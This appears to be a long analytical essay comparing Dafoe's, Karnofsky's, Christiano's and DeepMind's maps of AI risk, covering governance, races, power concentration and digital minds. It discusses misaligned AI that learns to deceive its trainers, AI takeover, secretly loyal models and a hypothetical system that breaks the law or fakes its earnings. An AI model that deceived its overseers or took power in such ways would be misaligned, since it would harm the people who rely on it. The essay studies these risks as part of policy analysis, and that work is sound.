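| AI safety | 9 | 24% |
| AI politics | 14 | 38% |
| AI ideal governance | 4 | 11% |

Dafoe gave safety more than twice as many pages as ideal governance, so he hardly neglected it. But that count includes all of the safety section's first page, which also contains the end of the forecasting section, and several other pages where citations take up much of the space. A good deal of the section is about accidents in ordinary software. The count also leaves out passages about safety elsewhere, especially in the discussion of races. Dafoe himself warns that page counts don't measure importance.

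### Are the right institutions enough?

The agenda's strongest claim is that the right institutions, which for Dafoe include norms and political arrangements as well as organisations, are plausibly close to necessary and sufficient for dealing with all four risks. He doesn't derive the claim, but a later remark about races suggests how it would apply to alignment. He worries that great caution before anyone deploys a powerful system may be close to a necessary and sufficient condition for safety and alignment. Institutions would then work by making it easier for laboratories to be cautious. A laboratory that knows its rivals must also wait can give its researchers more time and hold back a system that fails its tests.

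He describes four international bodies that might do this, each stronger than the last. The first would only set safety standards, so that everyone knew what counted as compliance, and he considers it feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. The second would also check compliance and authorise countries to punish violations, roughly as the World Trade Organization does. The third could enforce the rules itself. The fourth, modelled on a plan to put dangerous nuclear materials under an international authority, would develop the technology and hold a monopoly on it.

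Whether any of these could secure alignment depends on which view in the table of costs is correct. If safety is easy, companies may achieve it without much help. On the medium views, institutions could provide the extra time and money needed. But if nobody can align a superhuman system however long they try, institutions can prevent disaster only by stopping everyone from building one. The sufficiency claim therefore assumes either that alignment is possible with enough time or that a ban could last.

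Dafoe allows for the second possibility. He writes that safety may require central control over AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects and the power to shut them down. But an authority with those powers would have some of the tools that make totalitarianism robust, so a remedy for one of his four risks could increase another. He recognises the danger and asks for the least intrusive arrangement that would work. He mentions elections, independent courts and the division of power as familiar protections against capture, but doesn't offer a design.

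If the "right" institutions are by definition the ones that get people to do whatever safety requires, they will be sufficient whenever safety is possible. The difficult question is then whether anyone can build them, and Dafoe's analysis is only partly encouraging. He suggests six conditions that make international cooperation more likely, and on four of them AI appears worse than other fields. Countries don't agree on what a treaty should contain, violations are hard to detect, being cheated could do a country great harm, and the temptation to cheat is strong. AI might do better on the other two if governments come to see racing as a threat to everyone's survival and if relations between China and the West stay as cooperative as he judged them to be in 2018.

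The other half of the claim, that institutions are necessary, is stronger for some risks than for others. An extremely cheap alignment method, the kind of technical miracle Dafoe mentions, might persuade even racing companies to use it, which would remove much of the danger from misaligned systems without any new treaty. But such a method wouldn't stop a dictator from using obedient weapons or protect a missile submarine from detection.

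Dafoe's claim supports putting governance ahead of alignment, because good institutions would take care of alignment along with the other three risks, while success at alignment would leave those three in place. People who put alignment first usually reason that nothing else will matter if it fails. Dafoe's claim doesn't imply that the next researcher should choose governance, because an institution can't require a safe method that nobody has invented, and better technical means of verification could ease two of the conditions on which AI does badly. By 2020 Dafoe was describing governance and alignment work as sometimes substitutes and sometimes complements. Less competition gives safety researchers more time, and progress on safety makes competition less dangerous.

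### Later statements

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) strengthened the case that technical work alone is not enough. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, they objected to sorting every danger into misuse, where somebody means harm, or accident, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. They added structural risk, which arises from the situation in which people act. Their example is the view, still disputed among historians, that railways helped cause the First World War. On this view, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, even though nobody misused the trains and they worked as intended.

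The structural view assumes that changing one person's behaviour often leaves the level of risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. They apply the idea to a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Investigators found that the car's vision system, which commentators had first blamed, detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the collision. But engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an overly sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Their chief executive was reportedly considering cuts to the project at the time.

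The crash is good evidence that a working safety device doesn't help if people have reasons to disable it. It is weaker evidence that institutions are enough. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that domestic regulators often lack money and expertise, and that countries have no common authority above them. The crash also wasn't purely structural, since the engineers might have saved a life by leaving the brake on.

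In 2020 Dafoe argued that the priority of alignment depends on how AI develops. If a single superintelligent system might emerge suddenly and soon, he thought it made sense to concentrate on safety and on the few groups likely to build it. If AI spreads through society as many specialised systems, or as a general technology like electricity, he thought danger could arise in more scenarios and researchers would need a much wider range of expertise. He was unsure which picture was right and recommended a broad portfolio. He also said that indirect causes can deserve as much attention as direct ones, just as policies that reduce smoking may prevent more harm from cancer than investment in chemotherapy.

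Alignment gradually became a more political subject in Dafoe's work. In his slides *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, he keeps safety in the technical landscape but also lists safety and alignment among the political challenges of near-term AI, beside privacy and fairness. In a 2022 chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, he describes alignment as a form of the principal-agent problem, in which one party must rely on another that may know more and want something else. President Kennedy had this problem with his generals during the Cuban Missile Crisis. With advanced AI, the agent may also be so much more intelligent that the principal doesn't know what to ask. Dafoe notes that AI researchers were doing almost all the work on alignment, and argues that experts on government and companies should contribute.

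Dafoe also became more cautious about institutions. In the chapter he says that strong global institutions for powerful AI would be a historically unparalleled challenge, but "ultimately may be required" to avoid the greatest risks of competition between great powers. Here he suggests that they may be necessary, without saying whether they would be enough.

By February 2025 Dafoe was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. The host of the 80,000 Hours podcast introduced him as someone who thinks that cooperative AI might be about as important as aligned AI. Dafoe said he joined the company because he could advise its leaders better from inside, and because a few people's ideas and character often matter a great deal at critical moments. Although this may seem to conflict with his writing on structural risk, in which changing one person's behaviour often makes little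 difference, he has also argued that people should avoid efforts that the system will fully offset and look for places where their efforts will last. He evidently regards the leadership of a major AI company as one of those places.

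## What does Karnofsky list beside misaligned AI?

Karnofsky lists five issues besides misaligned AI: power imbalances, the early applications of AI, new forms of intelligent life, policies and norms that outlast rapid change, and the speed of development. Karnofsky chose to concentrate on misaligned AI, one of several dangers that Dafoe looked to institutions to deal with at once.

The list builds on a series of posts he wrote in 2021. In *The "most important century" blog post series*, he explains that for most of history more resources supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. This loop broke a couple of centuries ago, when extra wealth began to make people richer instead of more numerous. AI that could automate scientific and technological progress, which he calls PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), might restore the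 loop, because extra wealth would pay for more AIs to do research. A radically different future, perhaps with a civilisation spread across the galaxy, could then begin this century instead of thousands of years from now. In 2021 he gave transformative AI a better than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100.

### Caution and competition

The series ends with *Call to vigilance* instead of the usual call to action. In it, Karnofsky (2021) asks readers to take whatever robustly good actions they can, because it is often unclear which other actions would help and which would do harm. The previous post, *How to make the best of the most important century?*, explains the main reason for this uncertainty by contrasting two frames. In the "caution" frame, the main danger is that people build powerful AI too hastily and everyone loses. In the "competition"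 frame, what matters most is which governments, companies or people get it first, since they may end up making crucial decisions for everyone else.

Karnofsky supports the caution frame by ranking ways the world might change. He ranks misaligned AI worst, followed by what he calls adversarial technological maturity, in which rival groups have obedient AI systems that can copy themselves without limit, and each group races to expand or attacks before the others can. One dictator could end up in permanent control of much of the galaxy. It would be better if countries negotiated in advance, for example over how many digital people (conscious people who exist as software) each may create. The best outcome would be a long delay before any irreversible step, while people decided together what they wanted. He allows for exceptions to this order, such as a victory by people who deliberately inflict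 suffering, which could be worse than misaligned AI.

Someone who fears haste might discourage investment in AI, or set up meetings between rival powers, similar to the Pugwash conferences on reducing the risk of war. Someone who cares more about who wins the AI race might promote AI investment in less authoritarian countries, or help a trusted laboratory move faster. These efforts can work against each other. Helping the "right" laboratory speeds up the race and leaves less time for alignment. Appeals for caution are most likely to persuade people who already care about safety, so those people may lose their lead. The frames don't always conflict, since a country could hurry now to gain a lead large enough to slow down later.

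Which frame leads to better decisions depends heavily on how hard alignment is. Suppose that speeding up a well-meaning laboratory raises the chance of good leadership from 50% to 60%, but multiplies the risk of misaligned AI by 1.5. If that risk starts at 2%, the chance of getting both good leadership and aligned AI rises from 49% to about 58%. If it starts at 50%, the chance falls from 25% to 15%. With these invented figures, speeding up the laboratory does more good than harm only if the original risk is below 25%. Real estimates fall on both sides of such a threshold. Karnofsky cites an informal survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, whose estimates of the chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the value of the future ranged from below 5% to above 95%.

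He gave both frames serious weight but expected most people to favour competition for poor reasons. Helping good people beat bad ones is more exciting than preventing an impersonal disaster and can pay well. People also tend to be too sure which side is good.

Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, described a dilemma for a developer close to building extremely powerful AI. If the developer moves too fast, it may cause a catastrophe, and if it moves too slowly, a less careful developer may cause one instead. One developer's mistake could endanger all the others. Karnofsky hoped that cautious developers would together be strong enough to contain the rest. They could research alignment, demonstrate the dangers to doubters, make deals to avoid racing, keep dangerous information secret, support worldwide monitoring, and use safe AI to defend against unsafe AI. He thought the situation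 would be nerve-racking even if alignment took only about 10% more effort, because so many developers might not bother.

### The six issues

The list on Cold Takes begins with misaligned AI. Developers train systems largely by trial and error, rewarding results that look good. When the people giving the rewards are mistaken, they reward wrong answers and may unintentionally teach a system to deceive them. Karnofsky thinks that powerful systems trained incautiously would probably pursue outcomes nobody intended, much as a chess program pursues checkmate. These systems could defeat people without being cleverer than them, because companies might run so many copies that AI systems outnumbered humans and controlled a large share of the world's resources.

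AI could create power imbalances by speeding up technological progress. If it produces centuries of progress in a few months, a country that gets it a few months early may have technology centuries ahead of everyone else's. Karnofsky compares this to the time when a few small European states took over much of the world. Two equally matched countries might agree beforehand to share their resources and territory, but he doesn't know whether anyone could enforce such a deal. He also considers the danger of power spreading too widely. His example, from Bostrom, is a world in which do-it-yourself biology tools let anyone with basic training kill millions.

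The early applications of AI matter because AI may become good at some tasks before others. For instance, systems might become powerful tools of persuasion and cause widespread social dysfunction before they speed up science. With effort, people might instead make sure that early systems help them learn and find the truth.

Karnofsky later doubted his own example, and in July 2025, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he called the fear that AI will talk strangers into anything overrated. He argued that a million extra scientists would greatly advance a field, but political campaigns spend huge sums on persuasion and barely change anyone's vote. This evidence applies less well to AI, since no campaign can give every voter a patient and well-informed conversation partner. Karnofsky was much more worried about AI companions, because if 1% or 10% of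 the population became totally loyal to one, a misaligned system would have human allies ready to help it.

New life forms, such as digital people, raise questions that existing law wasn't designed to answer. If every copy of a digital person could vote, someone could decide elections by making billions of copies. A society might restrict copying or voting, but either restriction would be drastic if digital people are as conscious as we are. Karnofsky also asks whether it should be legal to create beings that will predictably suffer or will always support a particular party. The answers could have lasting effects, because someone might create billions of self-replicating minds designed to promote an ideology before anyone has agreed on rules.

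Karnofsky suggests that some policies and norms may change much more slowly than technology. A society that protects animals might keep doing so through an explosion of technological progress, while one with little regard for them might still treat them badly once it is advanced. If so, it would be worth improving the most durable norms beforehand. He is less convinced by another possible example, introducing a universal basic income now in case AI causes lasting unemployment. He questions how large the problem will be and sees no clear reason why such a policy would be easier to pass now than after people have lost their jobs.

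The last issue Karnofsky lists is the speed of development, and slowing it could help with several of the others. At a slower pace, a three-month lead would matter far less because it would amount to only three months of ordinary progress, and lawmakers would have longer to think about digital people. Karnofsky suggests agreements or regulations that slow everyone down together.

### Why misaligned AI still comes first

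In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky called misaligned AI "the number one thing" among several concerns. He said that a world of very capable AI systems doing exactly what humans wanted would also be very scary, and that he would still work on AI full time if he knew such a world was coming.

One of his reasons is that the other issues seem irrelevant if misaligned AI defeats humanity. There would be little point in a fair voting system for digital people if no government had any power. This reasoning is mostly right, even if a takeover might not kill everyone, as he believes. He told Wiblin that AI systems expanding through the galaxy could leave humans a pleasant life on Earth while giving up very little, but those humans would no longer decide much about the future.

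But several of the issues could affect whether a takeover happens. Races leave less time for safety, as Dafoe argued, so work on power imbalances and speed can reduce the risk of a takeover that would make the remaining issues moot. Advances in alignment may also do harm. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a "bad principal problem", in which better alignment helps a malicious operator misuse the system, and a "dangerous valley", in which a system becomes safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but remains too dangerous for everyone else.

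Karnofsky also says he can't be confident about particular goals in most of the other areas. He feels surest of two broad claims, that it would be bad for AI systems to defeat humanity (which corresponds to caution) and that it would be good for good decision-makers to make the key decisions (which corresponds to competition). The second claim gives less guidance, because two rivals may each say they have to win to protect the world from the other. He tentatively suggests trusting those who are willing to reduce their own chances of leading to avoid a catastrophe, but such developers are also more likely to lose the race.

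Even when a goal is clear, it can be hard to know which actions would help achieve it. Almost everyone can agree that an AI takeover would be bad, but Karnofsky found it hard to say whether starting a new AI laboratory makes one more or less likely.

Uncertainty about goals is a good reason not to campaign for a particular law on digital people, but it can be a reason to do research. Suppose legislators must choose between two rules, one that would do 10 units of good and one that would do 10 units of harm. If they have no idea which is which, the expected value of their choice is zero. If research gave them an 80% chance of choosing correctly, it would rise to 6. Someone who opposes the research would have to argue that it can't improve the odds, that nobody will listen, or that the decision can safely wait until people know more. Karnofsky thinks such questions are very hard, but he also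 worries that early decisions about new forms of life could be hard to reverse, and he wishes more people were thinking about these questions. His doubts are a better reason for his own choice of work than for everyone else to neglect the subject.

His remaining reasons depend more on circumstances. He thought misaligned AI was likely by default and hard to prevent, but that the odds would improve as more people understood the danger. He also considered it underrated, mainly relative to the wish to see the right people win. That comparison doesn't show that it was more neglected than the treatment of digital people or the choice of early applications. In 2023 he told Wiblin that alignment risk was "fairly overrated in some circles", though he still ranked it first.

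Karnofsky was especially doubtful about the most common ways of helping one side win. Some activists were trying to keep the United States ahead by telling its policymakers how important AI was. He feared that this would produce a reckless national project and provoke other countries into starting their own. Some of those countries might find it easier to mobilise government money, so the activists' efforts could even reduce America's chances of leading.

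His priorities also depend on what he expects if the world avoids catastrophe. In an appendix to the list, he guesses that average quality of life is more likely to rise than fall in the long run. Health, wealth and safety have improved with economic growth, and a rich enough society could give everyone a good life at little cost. But he also worries that a single cruel ruler might control everything, or that the most successful businesses might be those whose workers have no leisure. On balance, he is comfortable with trying to prevent catastrophes and trusting that the result will probably be good.

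That confidence makes it easier to give the other issues lower priority. MacAskill and Trammell compare the future with the best feasible one rather than with the present, and a future can be more pleasant than today while losing most of what was possible. People who use this standard have more reason to work on the rules and values that will shape the future, even if they agree with Karnofsky about how dangerous misaligned AI is.

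### Eleven research questions

Karnofsky's *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022) lists eleven questions, grouped under alignment, strategy and "takeoff" (the transition to very powerful AI). He thought a lack of good answers to such questions was holding back progress on the cause he considered most important, and estimated that fewer than 20 people had full-time jobs working on them.

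| Group | Questions |
|---|---|
| Alignment | How hard will alignment be? Which experiments could help us find out? Which well-defined research projects are most likely to help? What result would deserve a $1 billion prize? |
| Strategy | How should we value different long-run outcomes? How should we value nearer ones, such as a particular country developing transformative AI first? What would a realistic best case look like? What should a company or government do when it is close to building such AI? |
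| Takeoff | What will be the first hugely important applications? Will the change be sudden or gradual? How should people who fund this work invest their money? |

Seven of the eleven questions are therefore outside alignment, and the alignment questions are mostly about assessing the problem rather than solving it. Karnofsky wanted to know how hard alignment is because the answer would help funders decide whether to spend heavily on persuading people to cooperate or on helping trustworthy companies or countries lead.

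The prize question shows why Karnofsky wanted people to think before spending. A $1 billion prize would be meant to draw researchers away from their existing work. If the organisers soon realised they should have rewarded something else, they would have misdirected much of a small field. He complained that he couldn't describe even a hypothetical experiment that would convince him an AI system was safe.

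Several issues from the Cold Takes list reappear here. Early applications have their own question, and the value of delaying transformative AI by five years is an example under strategy. The rights of digital people and the choice of durable norms have no separate question, although both could matter to a realistic best case. Karnofsky thought AI companies wanted to do the right thing with aligned transformative AI but had very little to say about what that would be. He believed a convincing vision of a good outcome could win wide support from these companies and would be worth billions of dollars to people who care about the long-term future.

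### A playbook for misaligned AI

In June 2023, Karnofsky turned from questions to actions, proposing four measures in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (Karnofsky, 2023). He called it a "playbook" rather than a "plan" because he didn't think avoiding disaster required several unlikely things to all go right. He wanted each measure to help a little if it partly succeeded and a lot if it fully succeeded, even if people neglected the others.

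Modest progress in alignment research might be enough to make the first systems of roughly human ability safe. Developers could, for example, take more care not to reward a system that only appears to have done its job. Karnofsky told Wiblin about a hypothetical system that breaks the law to earn money, or fakes the earnings, and its owner, unaware of this, praises it. Once developers had reasonably safe systems, they could set huge numbers of them to work on alignment, and might get the equivalent of thousands of years of human research in a few months. He admitted there was "a lot to hate" about leaving the problem until the world was already changing fast. An ideal result would be a cheap method that still worked on systems far more capable than people.

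Standards and monitoring could begin with a crude, voluntary rule, such as a promise by companies not to release a system that could copy itself and survive on the internet unless they had strong evidence that it was secure and aligned. Once a few leading companies had promised this, those that refused might struggle to attract staff and customers. Governments could later hire the people who ran the tests and turn the standards into law. Karnofsky accepted that companies would find loopholes and that the rules might hold back the most responsible companies, but he thought even a weak standard could make companies more careful.

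A successful and careful AI lab could spend its profits on safety and show other companies which precautions are practical. If it gained a lead of several months, it could use the time for automated alignment research. Karnofsky considered such a lab the riskiest of the four measures, because every company can argue that it must move fast now to do good later. He disclosed that his wife, Daniela Amodei, was co-founder and president of Anthropic and owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

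That strategy works only if the careful laboratory has time to spare. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) says Anthropic's strategy seems to be to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use up its lead on alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month, which would leave Anthropic much less time for automated research than Karnofsky had imagined. CA23 also thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

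The last measure, information security, protects the others, because a thief with a copy of an advanced model could remove its safeguards and ignore every standard its developer had accepted. Karnofsky thought security could be useful without making theft impossible, since delaying a hostile government by several months might be enough to matter.

All four measures are meant to prevent a catastrophe from misaligned AI, but only one is technical alignment research. Karnofsky thought most people could reasonably choose among the four by personal fit, so he wasn't recommending that most people work on alignment when he put misaligned AI first. Two of the measures would also help with power imbalances, since good security keeps models away from would-be dictators and monitoring can detect other dangerous uses. None would settle the rights of digital people or ensure that society becomes wiser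 as quickly as it becomes more powerful.

### Views since joining Anthropic

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) continued to favour imperfect measures that companies could adopt soon. He argued that releasing early versions of risk-management practices and improving them later, as companies do with products, might be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough.

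Karnofsky joined Anthropic early in 2025 and now advises it on preparing for the risks of advanced AI. Much of his work concerns its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company commits to taking as its models become more capable. He told 80,000 Hours that he was "not exactly a neutral party" and that nobody would have regarded him as neutral at a nonprofit either, because of his marriage. These ties may bias his praise of the company, although his playbook included a careful AI lab before he worked for one.

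Karnofsky's priorities changed most on power imbalances. By July 2025 he thought the danger of a person using AI to take over the world might be roughly as important as that of AI taking over for itself. He still guessed that a human takeover was less likely, but suspected it would be worse, since people seem more likely than AI systems to be vindictive or to enjoy others' suffering. He now said his own community had been a little too focused on misalignment.

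Karnofsky described two ways such a takeover might happen. A head of state could hand the armed forces over to AI before more cautious rivals did, then use digital copies of himself to supervise everyone forever. Or someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and wait until governments had put it in charge of weapons and much of the economy. The second case falls between misuse and misalignment, because the model would obey the person who corrupted it and act against everyone who thought they were its operators.

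A company could make secret loyalties harder to create by requiring a second person to approve any training, even when the chief executive requests it. It could also train models to refuse to help with an illegal seizure of power. Karnofsky was wary of going much further, because a model that reported or sabotaged its users would sometimes accuse innocent people. But he was also reluctant to build systems that obey every order, since would-be dictators have always needed human helpers, whose consciences could lead them to refuse. A model that refuses to help with a coup is deliberately less obedient to its operator, so in this case making AI do what its operator wants would make the world more dangerous.

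The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (2024) considers a wider range of human decisions that could cause an existential catastrophe even if researchers solve alignment. These include deliberately using AI to develop weapons and recklessly deploying AI while neglecting safeguards.

Karnofsky also argued in 2025 that the race to build AI was not mainly a failure of coordination, because many developers either didn't believe in the risks or were happy to accept them. In the earlier minefield post, he had worried about two companies that would both love to go slowly but couldn't trust each other. If everyone who shared his fears left the industry, he now expected progress to slow only slightly and the remaining companies to welcome the news. Wiblin suggested that the leading companies might have been more willing to slow down together a few years earlier,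 when there were fewer of them and their leaders were more worried. Karnofsky partly agreed, and added that he would be embarrassed if most of his competitors turned out to secretly want to slow down.

Karnofsky's argument that one company would achieve little by withdrawing doesn't make an enforceable limit on the speed of AI development any less valuable. He said that he would like development to slow down, and that if everyone thought as he did, they would probably pause it until developers could make a strong case for safety. He saw no way to reduce the risk to a low level without government policy. Meanwhile, he recommended pressing companies to adopt cheap precautions, as animal welfare campaigners had done with cage-free eggs. He estimated that perhaps half or more of the companies that made cage-free pledges kept them, and he considered the campaign the most successful programme Open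 Philanthropy had funded.

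## Do the maps put the same things beside alignment?

Dafoe and Karnofsky discuss many of the same dangers, while Christiano leaves most of them to a single box, "cope with impacts". The table compares how the three maps treat ten subjects. "Named" means the author raises the subject in the map itself, however briefly. "Implied" means the author doesn't raise it, but one of the map's parts would naturally include it. Christiano's column uses the boxes on his slide, and Karnofsky's uses his list on Cold Takes.

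| Subject | Christiano | Dafoe | Karnofsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | Implied | Named | Named |
| War | Implied | Named | Implied |
| Races between developers | Implied | Named | Named |
| Slow loss of values through competition | Implied | Named | Named, in an appendix |
| Misuse | Implied | Named, in passing | Implied |
| Unemployment and inequality | Implied | Named | Named (unemployment only) |
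| Moral status of digital minds | Absent | Absent | Named |
| Competence of systems | Named | Named | Absent |
| Choice of values | Implied | Named | Implied |
| Pace of development | Implied | Named | Named |

None of the ten subjects appears in all three maps. Dafoe names nine, Karnofsky six and Christiano one, but Dafoe's agenda runs to more than 50 pages and Christiano's map fits on a slide. The choice of rows also favours Dafoe and Karnofsky, since most rows are dangers that one of them wrote about at length. A different choice would change the count. For example, there is no row for Karnofsky's question of which uses of AI should come first, though Dafoe also raises it when he asks whether AI that makes people wiser will arrive before AI that can launch a decisive cyberattack.

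### Entries that need explaining

In Christiano's column, "implied" is weak evidence of agreement, because a box for the impacts of AI could include almost anything. Two entries have a firmer basis. Races and the pace of development belong with paying the alignment tax, since a company can accept the tax by waiting and may refuse it because it fears a rival. The choice of values is implied because intent alignment leaves open what the operator should want, so society has to deal with the results. Moral status is marked "absent" because coping with AI is different from working out what people owe to AI. A reader who counts new minds among AI's impacts could reasonably change that entry to "implied".

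The misuse row covers people such as criminals and terrorists, but not dictators, who come under concentration of power. Dafoe mentions misuse mainly as something for technical safety researchers to reduce, for instance by making self-driving cars resistant to a mass hack by terrorists. Karnofsky comes close to discussing misuse when he worries about powerful technology spreading too widely. He also comes close to discussing war when he suggests that rival countries agree in advance to share territory, but he doesn't say what might happen if they failed to agree.

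Competence is missing from Karnofsky's list, probably because he looks for issues that could change the future permanently, and people can usually repair a system that merely works badly. Dafoe gives the 2010 "flash crash" as an example of how serious such failures can be. Automated trading programs made 20,000 erroneous trades, and American markets suddenly lost about a trillion dollars in value. Automatic safeguards stopped the crash before any human intervened.

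Some entries match although the authors ask different questions about them. Dafoe mostly wants to predict the pace of AI development. He asks, for example, whether a better algorithm could suddenly use a large stock of existing computers and cause a jump in ability. Karnofsky asks whether people should slow development down. Dafoe even includes "expeditious progress" among the policy goals that he, Bostrom and Carrick Flynn proposed for a world with superintelligent AI.

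Dafoe and Karnofsky also differ on jobs. Dafoe thinks AI is very likely to increase inequality, because digital products cost little to copy, so the leading company can serve nearly everyone, and because income will move from workers to the owners of capital. Karnofsky mentions unemployment mainly to say that he isn't convinced it should be a priority.

### A government that makes its rule permanent

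Suppose a government has AI systems that reliably obey it. The government uses them to watch its citizens, break up opposition groups and run the police and army, until nobody can remove it.

On Christiano's tree, this belongs under coping with impacts. The systems are trying to do what their operator wants, so alignment has succeeded, and greater competence would only make them better at repression. But "coping" suggests responding after the fact, when nobody may be able to respond. The useful work would be deciding beforehand who may operate such systems and under what limits. No branch of the tree covers that question, because alignment takes the operator as given.

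Dafoe covers the problem most fully. Totalitarianism is one of the four catastrophes he discusses, and his section on domestic politics lists six things that could make a government more or less democratic. Four are control over wealth and the technologies of surveillance, repression and persuasion. The other two, personal AI advisers and tools for collective action, might help citizens resist. With a collective action tool, for instance, a voter could promise to support a third-party candidate if 40% of the electorate did the same. In his section on institutions, Dafoe also asks how to prevent totalitarian capture.

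Even so, a researcher could not answer the whole question using the politics section alone. Dafoe suspects that good personal advisers would require something close to artificial general intelligence, and so would probably arrive late. If tools of repression come first, a government might entrench itself before its citizens have the means to stop it. The agenda covers the order in which abilities arrive under the technical landscape, and safeguards against capture under ideal governance.

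Karnofsky's list spreads the problem across more places. His discussion of power imbalances is about which country or coalition leads, with little on what a leading government might do to its own people. Authoritarian rule gets a paragraph in the appendix. The clearest account of how a regime could become permanent is in the passage on digital people, who need not age or die. Karnofsky imagines that whoever controls their virtual world could program it to return to an earlier state whenever a new leader or religion became dominant. He finds this disturbing but notes that the same stability could protect human rights forever.

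Someone who worked only on power imbalances might therefore help a democracy win the race and overlook the danger that its own leaders would abolish elections.

### Aligned companies in ruinous competition

Suppose many companies have well-aligned AI, and each has to put all its resources into growth to keep up with the others. One by one, they give up leisure, art, family life and human control over decisions.

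This problem also belongs under coping with impacts on Christiano's tree, but it looks much like the alignment tax. A company that lets people make important decisions, or gives its workers evenings off, is at a disadvantage against rivals that don't. The tree attaches a tax only to alignment. A method that eliminated the alignment tax would leave these other disadvantages in place, and an agreement among companies to accept delays for the sake of alignment would not necessarily cover them.

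In his introduction, Dafoe calls this outcome value erosion from competition, but none of his nine numbered sections has it as its main subject, and a study of it would need to draw on three of them. In the section on the world economy, he explains how a few AI companies could capture most of the profits, since more customers bring more data, which improves the product and attracts more customers. He considers that section most relevant while AI has no strategic military value, because he expects security concerns to dominate once it does. In the section on races, he describes competitors giving up safety, transparency and democracy to gain an advantage. In the section on values, he asks what people would want to keep.

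Karnofsky raises the problem only in his appendix, where he sets aside the special role of AI and considers how good a merely sped-up future would be. He imagines a business that copies its most productive people just as they are about to start work, so that it never has to let anyone rest. But he also thinks this could turn out well if property law survives, since ordinary people might then own these companies through mutual funds and spend the profits on things they enjoy. *Alignment is not all you need*, by contrast, argues that efficient markets would speed up the replacement of people.

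Ordinary shareholders offer more comfort if competition reduces only their share of the world's resources, not the amount they have. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One reinvests all its profits and grows by 10% a year, while the other pays half its profits to its investors and grows by 5%. After a century, the second company accounts for less than 1% of their combined size, but it is more than 130 times as large as when it started, and its investors could live extremely well. But if both companies need the same land and energy, the larger one may be able to outbid the smaller one for all of it, and then very little of what people value would survive.

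### Three later maps

Several groups have since drawn maps for other purposes. Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, review a list of problems on which alignment comes third. The list comes from AI2050, a five-year, $125 million programme that Eric and Wendy Schmidt set up to support research. The list is based on imagining that it is 2050 and AI has been hugely beneficial, then asking which problems people solved to get there.

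The list begins with making AI more capable and assuring its performance. Alignment is third, followed by finding great applications, dealing with economic disruption, including everyone, deploying AI responsibly, dealing with geopolitical disruption, governing the technology well, and managing the philosophical disruption of living with it. The list gives more room to benefits than the earlier maps do, as its starting point would suggest. It also includes harms that a list of only catastrophes would leave out. For instance, Leech and colleagues point out that commercial systems seem to recognise objects from wealthy homes better than objects from poor ones.

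The alignment problem on this list is to match a system's goals with "human goals", which is broader than serving an operator. A dictator's obedient robot army would be aligned in Christiano's sense, but arguably not in this one, because most of the humans it controls don't share the dictator's goals. The permanent government might therefore count as a failure of both alignment and governance. The competing companies could fall under economic disruption, responsible deployment or governance.

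*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent AI from seriously harming humanity. Its lead author, Rohin Shah, also summarised Christiano's slide in 2019, and Dafoe is a co-author. The paper sorts risks by the kind of remedy they require.

| Risk area | What goes wrong | Main driver | Treatment in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
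| Misuse | A user gets a system to do harm that its developer didn't intend | A hostile user | Keep dangerous abilities away from hostile users through security, training, monitoring and limits on access |
| Misalignment | A system knowingly does harm that its developer didn't intend | A hostile AI system | Train the system to be aligned, and limit the damage if that fails |
| Mistakes | A system does harm without realising it | A complicated world | Out of scope, because ordinary safety engineering should make severe harm unlikely |
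| Structural risks | People, organisations or systems interact harmfully, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it | Incentives and culture | Out of scope, because solutions often need new norms or institutions |

If an AI system burns out a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance, Shah and colleagues at DeepMind would call that a mistake, and Christiano would call the system incompetent. The two maps differ on misalignment, because Shah and colleagues measure a system against what its developer intends, while Christiano measures it against what its operator wants. A chatbot that follows its developer's instructions and refuses to help a user build a bomb is behaving as intended under DeepMind's definition. Under Christiano's, whether it is misaligned depends on who counts as the operator, the developer or the user.

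Whether the permanent government counts as misuse depends on its relationship to the developer. It is misuse if the government is an ordinary customer that breaks the developer's rules. But if the government built the AI itself, or has the developer's support, nobody is acting against the developer's intent, so the case is neither misuse nor misalignment. It isn't a mistake, since the systems know what they are doing. It isn't clearly structural either, because a change of heart by one dictator might prevent it. Shah and colleagues say their four areas overlap and don't cover everything, and this is an important case that they leave out.

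The competing companies fit easily under structural risks, as do most failures that arise when many people delegate to many AI systems. The paper makes no plan for these risks. But Shah and colleagues describe technical solutions as only half of the picture, and they suggest one way their work could help with the rest. If developers learn to train models to meet loosely worded standards, governments will be able to write such standards into regulations.

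The closest thing to an official list is in the report that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, wrote it with advice from experts whom more than 30 countries and international organisations had nominated. The writers had full control over the content and made no specific policy recommendations, so the list isn't a position that the governments agreed on. It sorts eight risks into three categories:

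| Category | Risks |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability challenges; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market impacts; risks to human autonomy |

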